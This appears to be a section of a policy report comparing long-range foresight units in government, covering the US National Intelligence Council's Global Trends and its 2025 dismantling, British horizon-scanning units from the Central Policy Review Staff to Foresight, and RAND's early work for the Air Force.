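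Some of the boldest claims are too vague to test. In 2008, for example, the council forecast that the postwar international system would be "almost unrecognizable by 2025". Fontaine and Burton cited this forecast in *Eye to the Future* to argue for more policy planning. By 2025 the system was under great strain, but the same five countries held permanent seats on the Security Council, and NATO and the International Monetary Fund were still operating.

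Admirers of Global Trends usually point to its passages on pandemics. The late 2004 edition, which looked ahead to 2020, described a disease like the 1918 influenza that might halt travel and trade. In 2008 the council described a new, easily transmitted respiratory illness and considered China or Southeast Asia a likely starting point. One of the 2017 scenarios included a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduced travel. Treverton says the 2004 passage set out "almost exactly what in fact occurred" with Covid-19. This is a little generous, since the passage put the worst damage in the crowded cities of poor countries, and the virus also killed many people in rich ones. Many epidemiologists were giving similar warnings after the 2003 SARS outbreak. Still, the council took the danger seriously and warned officials about it sixteen years early.

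### Whether anyone acted

It is hard to find a government decision that followed from a Global Trends forecast. Treverton and Kojm do not mention one, though both had every reason to. The best candidate is the large programme of pandemic flu preparation that President Bush launched in 2005, the year after the council's first detailed warning. But bird flu was spreading in Asia at the time, and Bush's aides later credited a history of the 1918 epidemic that he had read on holiday.

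The council's public papers did have smaller effects. Its work on infectious disease around 2000 led the Centers for Disease Control to lend it officials. Staff at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, valued the papers on water, food and health because they could share them freely with foreign governments.

Treverton preferred a public report for a practical reason. If the council had given officials a long secret document about the distant future, he wrote, they would have thanked it profusely "but never opened the report". Press coverage might at least make them ask an assistant what the council was up to. This is a sensible way to get attention, but an incoming national security adviser could still find the report interesting and do nothing about it. No department had commissioned Global Trends, no official had to reply to it, and the council avoided recommending policies.

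A named reader would not have been enough, however. The council also writes National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal secret assessments for senior officials. In an October 1990 estimate, it correctly predicted the break-up of Yugoslavia, but Treverton says this had virtually no effect on policy. In January 2003 the council warned that an invasion of Iraq would increase terrorism and that Iraqis would resent an occupation, but the Bush administration had already made up its mind. Treverton credits a mid-1990s estimate on Bosnia with more influence. President Clinton hoped to bring American troops home by the end of 1996. The council concluded that a quick NATO withdrawal would almost certainly restart the civil war, and the troops stayed.

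Officials still had a decision to make on Bosnia, but they had none pending on Yugoslavia in 1990 and no real one left to make on Iraq in 2003. A report on the world in 2035 will rarely arrive when officials have a relevant decision to make. George (2019), a former national intelligence officer, reaches a similar conclusion in *Truth to Power*, a review of a book by eight former chairmen. He writes that policymakers probably ignore a long-range forecast if it is negative or not on their immediate agenda, though he hoped that a few readers were different.

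### The pull of current intelligence

After the 2004 reform, the council's officers also had to brief the committees of cabinet members and deputies that prepare the president's decisions. In 2016 the council produced about 700 papers, more than half of them memos to the national security adviser or other senior White House staff. Some of these memos addressed useful questions, such as how Vladimir Putin would respond to a particular American move. But Treverton thought that together they crowded out strategic work, and George reports that the number of formal estimates fell steeply.

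Kojm, who left in 2014, gives a different account. Support for policy meetings tripled between 2010 and 2014, but he says the number of estimates also rose by half, even though the staff shrank by 6 per cent. Officers who sat in the meetings learned what policymakers needed and so wrote better estimates, much as Robert Gates had argued in the 1980s. The two accounts cover different years, so both may be accurate. Even Kojm says that the council initiated only a few of its major papers each year.

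The president's daily brief also draws analysts towards short-term work. A separate ODNI staff runs the brief and the CIA writes most of it, but the council borrows its analysts from the same agencies. Heidenrich (2007), in *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, quotes a survey in which one analyst said that long-term products had taken 60 per cent of the working week fifteen years earlier and now took 20 to 25 per cent. That is one person's estimate, though others in the survey had the same complaint. About half of all analysts at the time had less than five years' experience, so many of them had done very little long-term work.

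The effect on promotion is less well documented, but long-range work would give an analyst less to show a promotion panel. An analyst who writes ten items for the daily brief can tell the next panel that the president read them. If a colleague who started in the same month spends the year on water shortages in 2040, nobody will know whether that work was any good until both have retired. Kojm says the agencies came to value joint work more after 2010, which should have helped people on loan to the council, but most of that work was for policy meetings rather than Global Trends.

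### Academics as intelligence officers

One way around this problem was to hire people whose careers did not depend on the agencies. Colby wanted the posts open to outsiders from the start, and the law allows the council to include experts from the private sector. In the 1990s Ezra Vogel, a Harvard scholar of China and Japan, covered East Asia, and the economics officer came from RAND. When Kojm created a post for technology, more than 70 people applied, and it went to a research professor. Several hundred experts from universities, think tanks and businesses also advised the council, most of them without security clearances.

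A professor on a three- or four-year tour has less to lose by annoying the CIA than an analyst who will soon return there. Outsiders also knew things the agencies did not. Kojm recalls that an economics officer who understood investors greatly improved drafts on Russia and Egypt. But CIA staff remained the largest group, at about 40 per cent.

Recruitment became harder after 2010, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, added managers alongside the national intelligence officers. These managers oversaw both intelligence collection and analysis, and they rated the officers' performance. Kojm, who reviewed the ratings as chairman, considered the system fair. George says it hurt the council's standing and deterred accomplished experts.

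### The events of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelan migrants, claiming that Venezuela's government controlled the gang Tren de Aragua. The council assessed that it did not. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing The New York Times, reported that Joe Kent, Gabbard's chief of staff, asked in April for "some rewriting" so that the council's assessment "is not used against the DNI [Gabbard] or POTUS [Trump]".

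In May Gabbard removed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who had become head of the Strategic Futures Group in 2019. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused Gabbard of "purging intelligence officials" over an inconvenient report, according to Defense One (2025). ODNI later described the pair as "politicized leadership". Gabbard also decided to move the council from CIA headquarters to ODNI's buildings, as PBS reported in *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*. The move would put the council's staff near the director they worked for, after twenty years of working elsewhere. Just Security noted that ODNI was taking tighter control of analysis without a change in the law.

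On 20 August Gabbard announced that she would reorganise the whole office. Its staff had fallen from nearly 2,000 to about 1,500 since February, and she planned to cut it to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). The council took over work on cyber threats, weapons proliferation and foreign influence from other centres, but lost its long-range team. Gabbard also told ODNI's research agency to fund solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts.

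ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gave the official reason. Gabbard's staff had reviewed the draft 2025 Global Trends and found that it broke "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to spread a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security ...". The *Fact Sheet* also accused the External Research Council, a group of outside advisers formed in late 2024, of bringing politics into intelligence, though the National Intelligence Council had long seen its use of outsiders as a strength.

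### What the public can check

ODNI has not published the draft, named a passage that broke the standards, or said which standard it broke. The complaint about the president's priorities is also an odd criticism of analysis, because a forecast can conflict with all of them and still be careful work. The 2004 law was partly meant to protect analysts who write such forecasts.

Former officials told The New York Times that the real objection was to the report's treatment of climate change, which was awkward for an administration that promotes fossil fuels. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment had dropped climate change in March 2025, although Gabbard said she had not told them to avoid it, as Axios reported in *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, denied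 that the series had ever had a political agenda and called the attack on its staff "basically offensive and wrong", according to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, argued in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that almost no other intelligence product is so detached from current policy debates. He is right about the earlier editions, but that does not show what this one contained.

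A milder version of Gabbard's charge is plausible. People who spend two years talking to academics, charities and foreign officials may absorb their outlook without intending to, and Treverton concedes that the early editions were too cheerful about globalisation. But that would be a reason to publish the draft with a critical reply. The CIA was a little more open when it withdrew or revised 19 reports in February 2026, also citing poor standards and political bias. It released three of them in redacted form, and former officials who read them found no sign of bias or shoddy work, according to *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026). Nobody outside the government can check the Global Trends draft in this way, so the accusation remains unproven. The political motive is much clearer in the Venezuelan case, because Joe Kent put it in writing.

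The timing of the reports also mattered. In 2017 the council published its report while the outgoing president's officials could still approve it. In 2025 it had only a draft when the administration changed, so officials who had never asked for the report could decide whether anyone saw it.

### No successor so far

Gabbard left in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, the acting director, continued the cuts. Staff on loan were apparently sent home that month, as DiMolfetta reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (2026). In July Pulte announced a 30 per cent staff reduction, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026).

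*Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who took over in August, has undone several of his predecessors' projects and wants to restore the office's traditional work. He has also asked some dismissed employees to return (Political Wire, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026). But the CIA is reluctant to lend analysts to the council, according to Intelligence Online (*Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA*, 2026). As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a new futures group or another Global Trends. If the next edition takes two years, as the 2017 one did, work will have to start soon for it to be ready for the change of president in January 2029.

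Since October, Clayton has also led AI policy at the White House, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). National Intelligence Estimates go out under the director's name, so an estimate on AI risks would now need the approval of the person responsible for the policy it might criticise. Kent's worry about slant applies especially strongly to such an estimate.

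### The council on the four tests

The Global Trends staff had the access they needed. They could see secret intelligence, though they had little use for it, and could meet almost any expert in the world. The council's officers also had regular access to the White House, which few long-range units have.

The council was fairly candid for a long time. It published discouraging forecasts under presidents of both parties, and from 2000 it treated American power as one of the forces shaping the world, a subject that intelligence analysts had traditionally avoided. The Venezuelan assessment shows that its analysts were still willing to contradict a president in 2025. Global Trends itself was less risky to publish, because a scenario about 2040 seldom implies that a particular official's policy is failing.

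The weakest point of the Global Trends reports was their influence on decisions. They informed many people and may have shaped how some of them thought, but no important decision was clearly based on one.

The council has survived, with its place in law intact, but the Strategic Futures Group has not. No law seems to have required Global Trends, but ODNI has a legal duty to give Congress an annual threat assessment, and Gabbard delivered one in March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). A similar duty might have kept Global Trends going, although the annual assessment's missing climate section suggests that it would not have protected what the analysts wrote.

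## Horizon scanning in the British government

Since 1971, British governments have repeatedly set up and later closed long-term analysis teams in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Foresight, a programme of studies that look up to 80 years ahead, has lasted since 1994 and has spent almost all of that time in other departments. In 2013 and 2014, MPs and ministers argued in public about whether such work belongs at the centre of government.

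| Unit | Years | Where it sat | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Policy Review Staff | 1971–1983 | Cabinet Office | Margaret Thatcher abolished it |
| Foresight | 1994 onwards | Cabinet Office until 1995, then a series of departments | Still running |
| Prime Minister's Strategy Unit | 2002–2010 | Cabinet Office | David Cameron's government disbanded it |
| Horizon Scanning Centre | 2005–2014 | Alongside Foresight | Merged into the Cabinet Office programme |
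| Strategic Horizons Unit | 2008–2010 | Cabinet Office | Closed |
| Horizon Scanning Programme | 2013 to 2016 or later | Cabinet Office, jointly with the Government Office for Science from 2014 | Ended, with no public date |

### The Central Policy Review Staff

Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister, created the Central Policy Review Staff in 1971. A white paper the year before had promised "better analysis of policy" and clearer priorities, according to The Critic. The unit had fewer than 20 staff, roughly half of them civil servants on loan and half outsiders. Its first head was Victor Rothschild, a biologist who had run research at Shell. The unit worked for the cabinet as a whole and had no natural protector. Every other minister had a department to defend, which the unit might criticise.

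In a speech in September 1973, Rothschild warned that by 1985 Britain would be far poorer than France or Germany unless it changed its ways. Heath, who was promising the country growth, reprimanded him. A paper the staff wrote for Thatcher's cabinet in 1982 did them more harm. According to The Sunday Post, it proposed replacing free universal healthcare with private insurance, charging for education and no longer raising benefits in line with inflation. Ministers revolted, and the paper leaked. Thatcher was less hostile to the proposals and secretly kept pursuing them after her ministers thought they had blocked them.

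Margaret Thatcher abolished the Central Policy Review Staff (CPRS) after winning the June 1983 election. In a written answer in Hansard (1983), Parliament's official record, she said that departments now had their own planning units and that she had a policy unit in Downing Street and special advisers. The National Archives' *Central Policy Review Staff* also suggests that special advisers had weakened the case for the CPRS. But the title of a file in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013) includes "Prime Minister's dissatisfaction with CPRS". The same file holds a December 1981 note in which the CPRS's director responds to her request for work on strategy for the next five years. She wanted long-term advice, then, but preferred to get it from people who worked only for her.

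### Foresight and the Strategy Unit

John Major's government launched Technology Foresight in 1994, in which panels of scientists and business people looked for promising technologies and markets. It belonged to the Office of Science and Technology, which Major moved from the Cabinet Office to the trade department in 1995. Times Higher Education reported assurances that the government would ring-fence the office's work and that the chief scientific adviser would keep direct access to the prime minister. In 2007 the office and its 84 staff moved to a new department for universities, according to Research Money's *UK science office moves to new department*. Two years later it joined the business department. Foresight moved with the office each time because it belonged to the chief scientific adviser, whose post no recent prime minister has tried to abolish.

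From 2002 Foresight ran fewer, deeper studies, each lasting about two years. HM Government's *Government Response to the Public Administration Select Committee’s Second Report* (2007) describes how officials tied these studies to policy. A department sponsored each study, a minister chaired a group of the people expected to act on it, and Foresight published an action plan with the findings. The group met again a year after the launch to check progress, and Foresight did another review after three years.

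Tony Blair built something closer to Heath's staff. Jill Rutter, a former civil servant working at the Institute for Government think tank, wrote in the New Statesman that in 1997 the civil service offered Blair nobody to work on his own priorities, so he created units to do it. The largest was the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit. Ministers told MPs that they had kept it separate so that daily crises would not take up its time. The unit had some clear results. Its 2005 report on disability, for example, led to a new government office, which reported on progress against each recommendation.

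Departments had not asked for much of the unit's other work. One former member told Rutter's colleagues, "All my things ended up in departments, dead as dodos." Cameron inherited the unit in May 2010, had no questions for it to answer, and disbanded it after six months. In the same year the Cabinet Office scrapped its security team, the Strategic Horizons Unit. That team had consulted many outsiders but, according to a critic quoted in Powerbase's *Strategic Horizons Unit*, had poor links to policymaking.

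The Horizon Scanning Centre survived. *The Future of Foresight*, by the School of International Futures (SOIF), explains that the government had set up the centre beside Foresight in 2005 to persuade civil servants that scenarios were worth their time. (SOIF trains organisations in foresight.) The centre published little, but it ran workshops and networks, and trained more than 100 officials between June 2011 and December 2012.

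### The flooding study

*Future Flooding*, published in April 2004, is probably Foresight's clearest success. The sponsoring minister was Elliot Morley of the environment department, which was responsible for flood defence in England. Morley had been a minister there or in its predecessor, the agriculture ministry, since 1997, so he had already dealt with several serious floods.

About 60 experts worked on the study. They wrote four scenarios for Britain's economy, society and carbon emissions up to the 2080s, and combined each with climate projections and a model of the country's rivers, coasts and flood defences. They first estimated the damage if flood policy stayed as it was, then tested different ways of reducing it. With unchanged policy, annual damage rose from about £1 billion to between £1.5 billion, in a future of slow growth, and £21 billion, in a future of fast growth and high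 emissions.

That is a huge range, but damage rose in all four scenarios, so ministers could act without deciding which one to believe. The experts also estimated that spending on flood management would have to grow by £10 million to £30 million every year, a figure the environment department could take to the Treasury.

The department was already preparing a new 20-year flood strategy, *Making Space for Water*, which appeared in 2005. In written evidence to MPs in 2013, the government said the study had significantly influenced that strategy, a 2008 review of flooding and a 2012 plan for the Thames estuary. The study's effect on spending is harder to isolate. In July 2007, during one of the worst flood summers on record, the government promised to raise annual spending from about £600 million to £800 million within three years. That increase was much steeper than the study recommended, so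 the floods must explain much of it. After 2010 the coalition government cut the flood budget to reduce the deficit, though the long-term projections had not improved.

Morley's department also had a pending decision, a budget, and legal responsibility for the problem. The same minister was in office from the start of the study until after the strategy came out, which is rare in British government. A committed sponsor helps most when it controls the relevant policies. Foresight's 2007 study of obesity had a sponsor too, the health department, and it shaped two national strategies. But other departments controlled much of what the study said mattered, such as transport and town planning, and obesity in England was higher in 2019 than when the study came out.

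### Jon Day's review

Jeremy Heywood became cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, in 2012. He thought the Cabinet Office knew too little about long-term work across government, and asked Jon Day to review that work. Day chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses the intelligence agencies' reports for ministers.

Day told MPs in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013) that he had found plenty of skilled staff, where he had expected too few, but that they worked in isolation from one another. They had often chosen their own subjects without a particular reader in mind, and finished reports were "thrown over the wall" to policy officials with nobody to follow them up. He thought the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* was excellent, but most of the rest of government did not know it existed. The review also complained that ministers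 and officials were "too focussed on tactical issues" to engage with problems up to 50 years away, as quoted in Chambers's *New structure to help plan for long term* (2013).

Heywood accepted all the recommendations. He chaired a group of permanent secretaries (the civil servants who run departments) that chose the topics. Day chaired a second group of less senior officials, known as GOSH, that tested the work. Below it, "communities of interest" drawn from the departments did the research and wrote papers of five or six pages. They began with emerging technologies, emerging economies, the supply of resources, young people's attitudes and population change.

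The plan for each topic was to agree a set of scenarios for the whole of government, then have each department work out what they meant for its own policies. The Cabinet Office had about two full-time staff for this, compared with about 20 on Foresight. Bernard Jenkin, who chaired another committee of MPs, doubted that the programme should answer to the cabinet secretary rather than the cabinet. Day told MPs that, by one academic's count, governments had tried to revive this kind of work nine or ten times since the 1950s and had failed every time.

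### The argument over location

The Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned Day and Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser, in December 2013. The following month it questioned Heywood and Oliver Letwin, the minister who had just taken over the programme. One MP asked why Day had led the review when the Government Office for Science, which housed Foresight, was the government's centre of expertise.

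Letwin told the Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2014) that the people who do horizon scanning are "least able to judge" whether it is going in the right direction. He compared them to an intelligence agency, whose reports the Joint Intelligence Committee examines from the customer's point of view so that no agency's agenda determines the result. By this reasoning, the review needed someone who had used such work and was not producing it. Heywood called this "a very good ex-post rationalisation" for choosing Day. He had wanted a senior, neutral person with some spare time who had seen the Ministry of Defence do horizon scanning well. Day had already given the MPs similar reasons, including that he was available.

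Letwin's principle is sound even if nobody applied it at the time. Producers tend to judge a report by its quality, and the quality of Foresight's reports was not in dispute. Heywood called some of them "brilliant pieces of work", but said that not all had much effect on how the government thought. Letwin compared the programme to a Rolls-Royce that purred along and delivered something every couple of years. He seemed to offer the Thames Barrier as an example of its practical value, although the barrier was finished in 1982, twelve years before Foresight began.

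In its May 2014 report, the committee agreed that Foresight's work was excellent but had too little effect. It attributed the lack of effect to the "non-central location" of the Government Office for Science in the business department. It called the government illogical for repeatedly refusing to move the science office to the Cabinet Office. Ministers had put horizon scanning there because it concerned every department, and the same was true of science.

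The government refused again in its reply, which the Science and Technology Committee printed in *Government horizon scanning* (2014). Ministers argued that the office benefited from sitting near the teams responsible for universities, research and industry, and that Walport already reported directly to the cabinet secretary.

The evidence for the committee's explanation is thin. *Future Flooding* influenced national policy from inside the trade department, and Day's review had found that the main problem was the lack of readers who had asked for the work. The Strategy Unit's former staff discovered that a report nobody has commissioned can go unread in the Cabinet Office as easily as anywhere else. But the MPs had found an inconsistency. If a direct line to the cabinet secretary was enough for science, the government needed to explain why horizon scanning required a new structure at the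 centre.

The committee's other main criticism appears in the title of UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). Everyone on the two senior groups was a civil servant. Day had told the MPs in December that he wanted to bring in outsiders. When the chairman asked whether this "should" or "will" happen, Day replied, "Should, at the moment." Heywood thought outside experts would be more useful in the communities of interest, which did the research.

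Ministers answered the charge by listing outsiders whom officials had already consulted, including the Royal Society, BP, the engineering firm Arup and the polling company Ipsos MORI. More than 200 people had also attended a two-day symposium in February. The papers clearly drew on outside knowledge, which answers part of the criticism. But none of these people sat on the groups that chose the topics and challenged the conclusions, where an echo chamber does the most harm.

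The MPs also wanted a public website with minutes of the senior groups' meetings. The government set up the website but did not publish the minutes, because ministers feared that officials would speculate less freely if their discussions were public. The first papers came out that December (Cabinet Office, *Horizon Scanning*, 2014).

Heywood made a partial concession in March 2014, two months before the committee reported, when he merged the Cabinet Office secretariat with the Horizon Scanning Centre. The Cabinet Office's *Introduction to the Horizon Scanning Programme Team* (2014) describes the new team's job as coordinating departments' work and testing it with experts. Walport, who became co-chairman of Day's group, told MPs in November that the joint work had brought his office closer to the Cabinet Office, according to Research Professional News' *My relationship with ministers is getting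 stronger, says Walport* (2014). Part of the science office had therefore moved to the centre, but Foresight stayed in the business department.

### The end of the programme

Heywood wanted each piece of the programme's work to yield some "so whats" that changed what policymakers did. He told the MPs that "we will quietly pack up and move on" if this had not happened in a couple of years.

Horizon scanning had produced a few results by the end of 2014. Officials had identified big data, the analysis of very large datasets, as a subject that affected every department, and the Cabinet Office had made it part of its normal work. A paper on countries that restrict exports of their raw materials had led to a standing group of directors from several departments. Both changed what officials discussed, but neither was a policy that someone outside government would have noticed. When MPs asked Day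 that December what still needed to improve, he replied that there was "not always a mechanism" for getting findings to ministers and that horizon scanning had to compete with the current agenda (Public Administration Select Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2014).

That committee, which Jenkin chaired, judged in 2015 that the central team of five was "much too small", according to Civil Service World. The programme was still running in January 2016, when Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* described its work. The Government Office for Science's *Foresight projects* says the programme "has now ended" but gives no date or reason. Day had left his post in 2015, and Cameron and Letwin left government in July 2016. Their departures may have contributed to the programme's end, but no public document establishes this.

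Horizon scanning is now mostly back with the Government Office for Science, where Foresight continues. The office's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* describes a team that trains civil servants, runs a network for them, advises on projects and watches new technologies. This work is separate from AISI's testing of AI models. The Cabinet Office has a smaller Foresight team in its Joint Data and Analysis Centre, which works with departments on problems that cut across them.

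Day's diagnosis still applies, although the organisation he designed no longer exists. The chief scientific adviser chooses Foresight's topics using criteria drawn from earlier projects. The first is whether the project has a clear customer in government, and others are whether the timing is right and whether there is an identifiable policy decision to inform.

### Officials who move on

In *Horizon scanning and the future* (2003), Geoff Mulgan, who directed the Strategy Unit, listed "short tenure in key posts" among the reasons governments do not naturally plan for the long term. Most senior British civil servants are generalists who advance by changing jobs, often to an unrelated subject. In *Better policy making* (2022), the Institute for Government was still complaining that the teams putting policies into practice changed their members and leaders too often.

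Foresight's timetable was poorly suited to officials who changed posts every two years. A typical study took two years, and the final review came three years after that, so an official who helped to commission the study would be in a third job by the time of the review. The third person in the original post would have to explain why the department had or had not acted on a promise they had no part in making. SOIF's *Long-term strategic planning in government* argues that officials and ministers tend to be rewarded for handling urgent problems, so few of them ask for long-range work, even when good work is available.

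The Strategy Unit's staff were civil servants on loan and outsiders on secondment or short contracts. This brought in people with fresh knowledge and no stake in a department's existing policy, and by 2007 the unit had hundreds of former members across government. But a civil servant on loan would soon return to a department that the unit might be criticising, much like the military officers in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Staff also often left a subject just when they were needed. The former member who complained of dead projects also thought that a civil service that wanted results "should never have allowed me to move on".

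Sponsors also leave office. Heath's staff lasted nine years after he lost office, but under prime ministers who had not created it. The Strategy Unit survived Blair's departure because Gordon Brown, from the same party, kept it, but it lasted only months under Cameron. Making the cabinet secretary responsible for the programme was a sensible response, since cabinet secretaries usually stay when governments change. But the arrangement still depended on one person's interest, which a successor had no duty to share, and neither Parliament nor any law required the programme to continue.

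### Whether the move to the centre was worth it

Access was good everywhere and best in the Cabinet Office. Day's communities of interest could draw on almost every department, and the Strategy Unit worked on the prime minister's questions. Foresight had less of this access, though its experts could find most of what they needed in published science.

The record on candour is mixed. Heath's think tank told ministers things they hated to hear. Day told MPs in 2014 that his programme had faced no political pressure and had not avoided difficult subjects. Yet its five opening topics did not include the financial system, five years after the worst banking crisis in living memory. The Treasury's top official sat on the group that chose them. There is no evidence that anyone vetoed the subject, but a committee of department heads is unlikely to commission work that embarrasses one of its members.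 In *Civil servants have built a telescope*, Ross (2013) doubted that a warning in 2005 would have made any government take on the banks, though he thought it would have made action more likely.

It is hard to show that the move to the centre increased the use of horizon scanning. The Strategy Unit changed policy on disability and child support, and the prime minister's backing surely helped. The 2013 programme had the cabinet secretary's backing, but its known effect was much smaller than that of a single Foresight study of floods. The comparison is a little unfair, because the programme had a tiny staff and only a few years, and departments may have used its papers without recording it. SOIF (2021) found only limited evidence on the impact of foresight work anywhere.

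The harm to a unit's survival is clearer. Four teams in the table were based wholly or partly in the Cabinet Office for most of their lives, and none of them still exists. The Horizon Scanning Centre lasted nine years beside Foresight before the central programme absorbed it. Foresight has outlasted every prime minister from John Major to Rishi Sunak. Some of this would have happened anyway, since a unit that works on a prime minister's priorities has little to do when that prime minister leaves, and a study of coastal erosion provokes less opposition than a plan to abolish free healthcare. But if ministers had moved the whole science office to the Cabinet Office in 2014, as the MPs wanted, Foresight would have depended on the same small group of sponsors. Under the present arrangement, if a new prime minister closed the team in the Joint Data and Analysis Centre, Foresight would remain and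 could rebuild it.

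## RAND, the Future of Humanity Institute and research outside the state

Researchers who leave government still need funding and, usually, an organisation to belong to. The RAND Corporation has been an independent non-profit since 1948, but in its early decades it depended mainly on one government contract. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford University from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. In March 2026 the economist Scott Wallsten proposed an AI governance institute funded by an endowment, with no host or client.

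### RAND's move out of an aircraft company

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working on military problems after it ended. Project RAND began in December 1945 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company in California, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The project's first report, on how to put a satellite into orbit, appeared in May 1946, eleven years before Sputnik. The researchers had three weeks to write it, according to RAND's *Our History*.

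Housing the project at Douglas created a conflict of interest, because the project's staff advised the Air Force on future aircraft and Douglas sold aircraft. Rival manufacturers suspected favouritism, while Douglas's managers feared that the Air Force was passing over their bids to look fair. In 1948 RAND became a separate non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in working capital, as Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* recounts. Even so, the Air Force supplied nearly all of RAND's income during the 1950s.

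RAND's contract with the Air Force was unusually broad. It paid for a continuing programme of research on intercontinental air warfare and did not list the studies RAND had to deliver. Managers could decline Air Force requests, and researchers could start work nobody had requested. The staff of about 200 included mathematicians, physicists, economists and psychologists.

### The strategic bases study

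In 1951 an Air Force planning office asked RAND how to choose sites for overseas bomber bases. The B-47, the main new bomber, could not reach Soviet targets from the United States without refuelling, so planners meant to move the force to Europe, North Africa and the Pacific when war looked likely, and to fight from there. RAND offered the problem to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, who nearly turned it down because it looked like dull logistics.

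Wohlstetter worked on it with Henry Rowen, Fred Hoffman and Robert Lutz. They noticed that the planners had asked how to reach the Soviet Union cheaply and had paid little attention to what Soviet bombers could do to the bases first. A base close to the target saves fuel, but it is also close to the enemy and gets less warning of an attack. The team compared four arrangements:

1. Fighting from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, as the Air Force planned.
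2. Fighting from overseas bases farther away.
3. Flying from the United States and refuelling in the air.
4. Flying from the United States and landing overseas only to refuel.

For each one, they estimated the cost of destroying a given set of targets after a Soviet surprise attack, and this changed the answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that one plan costs $10 billion for 1,000 bombers, of which 200 would survive an attack, and another costs $15 billion for the same number, of which 600 would survive. The first is cheaper per bomber, but it costs $50 million per surviving bomber, compared with $25 million for the second.

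The team estimated that about 120 Soviet atomic bombs could destroy at least three-quarters of the B-47s on the planned bases. Refuelling in the air avoided this danger but required a large and expensive fleet of tankers. The team rated the fourth arrangement best because each bomber would spend only a few hours on the ground within easy Soviet reach.

Wohlstetter's team then gave roughly 90 briefings, mostly to Air Force officers, and used their objections to improve the analysis. In August 1953 the team briefed General Thomas White, the vice chief of staff. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb that same month, which probably helped the team's case. The Air Force accepted the main recommendations that autumn. RAND issued the full report, which was meant to inform that decision, several months later, in April 1954.

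In its own history, RAND credits this work with helping to ensure that American bombers could survive a surprise attack and respond, which became central to deterrence. This is broadly fair, but the Air Force's bomber command was already buying tankers, and its commander, Curtis LeMay, already wanted to fight from home bases. The command also came to rely on air refuelling more than RAND had advised. Still, the link between analysis and decision is much clearer here than for anything in Global Trends. Like the British environment department with its flood study, the Air Force had a decision to make and a budget to spend. It also gave the team secret data on aircraft, bases and war plans, and the team spent two years on a question it had been free to rewrite.

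### Serving two masters

The arrangement came under strain when Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961. McNamara wanted to judge the armed services' spending plans himself, and he hired RAND people to help. Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics department, became the Pentagon's comptroller, and Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen also took senior posts. They compared the cost and likely results of rival weapons, as they had at RAND, and some of the Air Force's favourite projects did badly. McNamara cancelled Skybolt, a missile launched from bombers, and refused to put the B-70 bomber into production.

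RAND was meanwhile taking contracts from McNamara's office. It seemed to many officers that the Air Force had paid to train its own opponents. White, who had helped get the bases study accepted in 1953, wrote ten years later that he was "profoundly apprehensive" of the "defense intellectuals" in Washington. The Air Force tightened its supervision of RAND's contract and tried to limit the work RAND did for McNamara. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, largely sympathised with the Air Force, but others at RAND wanted more clients. Rowen replaced him in 1967, and RAND expanded into housing, health and city government.

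RAND's research in Vietnam shows how having a main client can bias research even if nobody orders a conclusion. In 1964 two RAND researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, interviewed prisoners and defectors and described the Viet Cong as a disciplined and highly motivated enemy. Leon Gouré then took over the project, shifted its focus to the effects of air power, and reported that bombing was damaging enemy morale. The Air Force, RAND's main client, was delighted, and Gouré briefed senior officials frequently. His colleagues came to doubt his methods, and RAND eventually replaced him. A researcher who brings a client good news gets more meetings and more money, and colleagues may take years to find the mistakes.

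### Federally funded research centres

RAND's early contract became a model for what American law now calls a federally funded research and development centre. Such a centre is a private organisation or a distinct part of one. A government agency sponsors it to meet a long-term need that the agency's staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. RAND runs such centres for the Air Force, the Army and the defence secretary's office, though RAND as a whole is not one.

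The sponsoring agency can give the centre work without holding a competition. It can also show the centre's staff secret plans and other companies' commercial data, which an ordinary contractor would seldom see. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and before renewing it the agency must review whether it still needs the centre.

In return, the centre must be objective, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsor. It may not use its privileged information to compete with private firms, and it generally cannot bid against them for federal contracts. It may take work from other clients only on terms the sponsor has agreed to. It may not do work the law reserves for officials, such as deciding policy.

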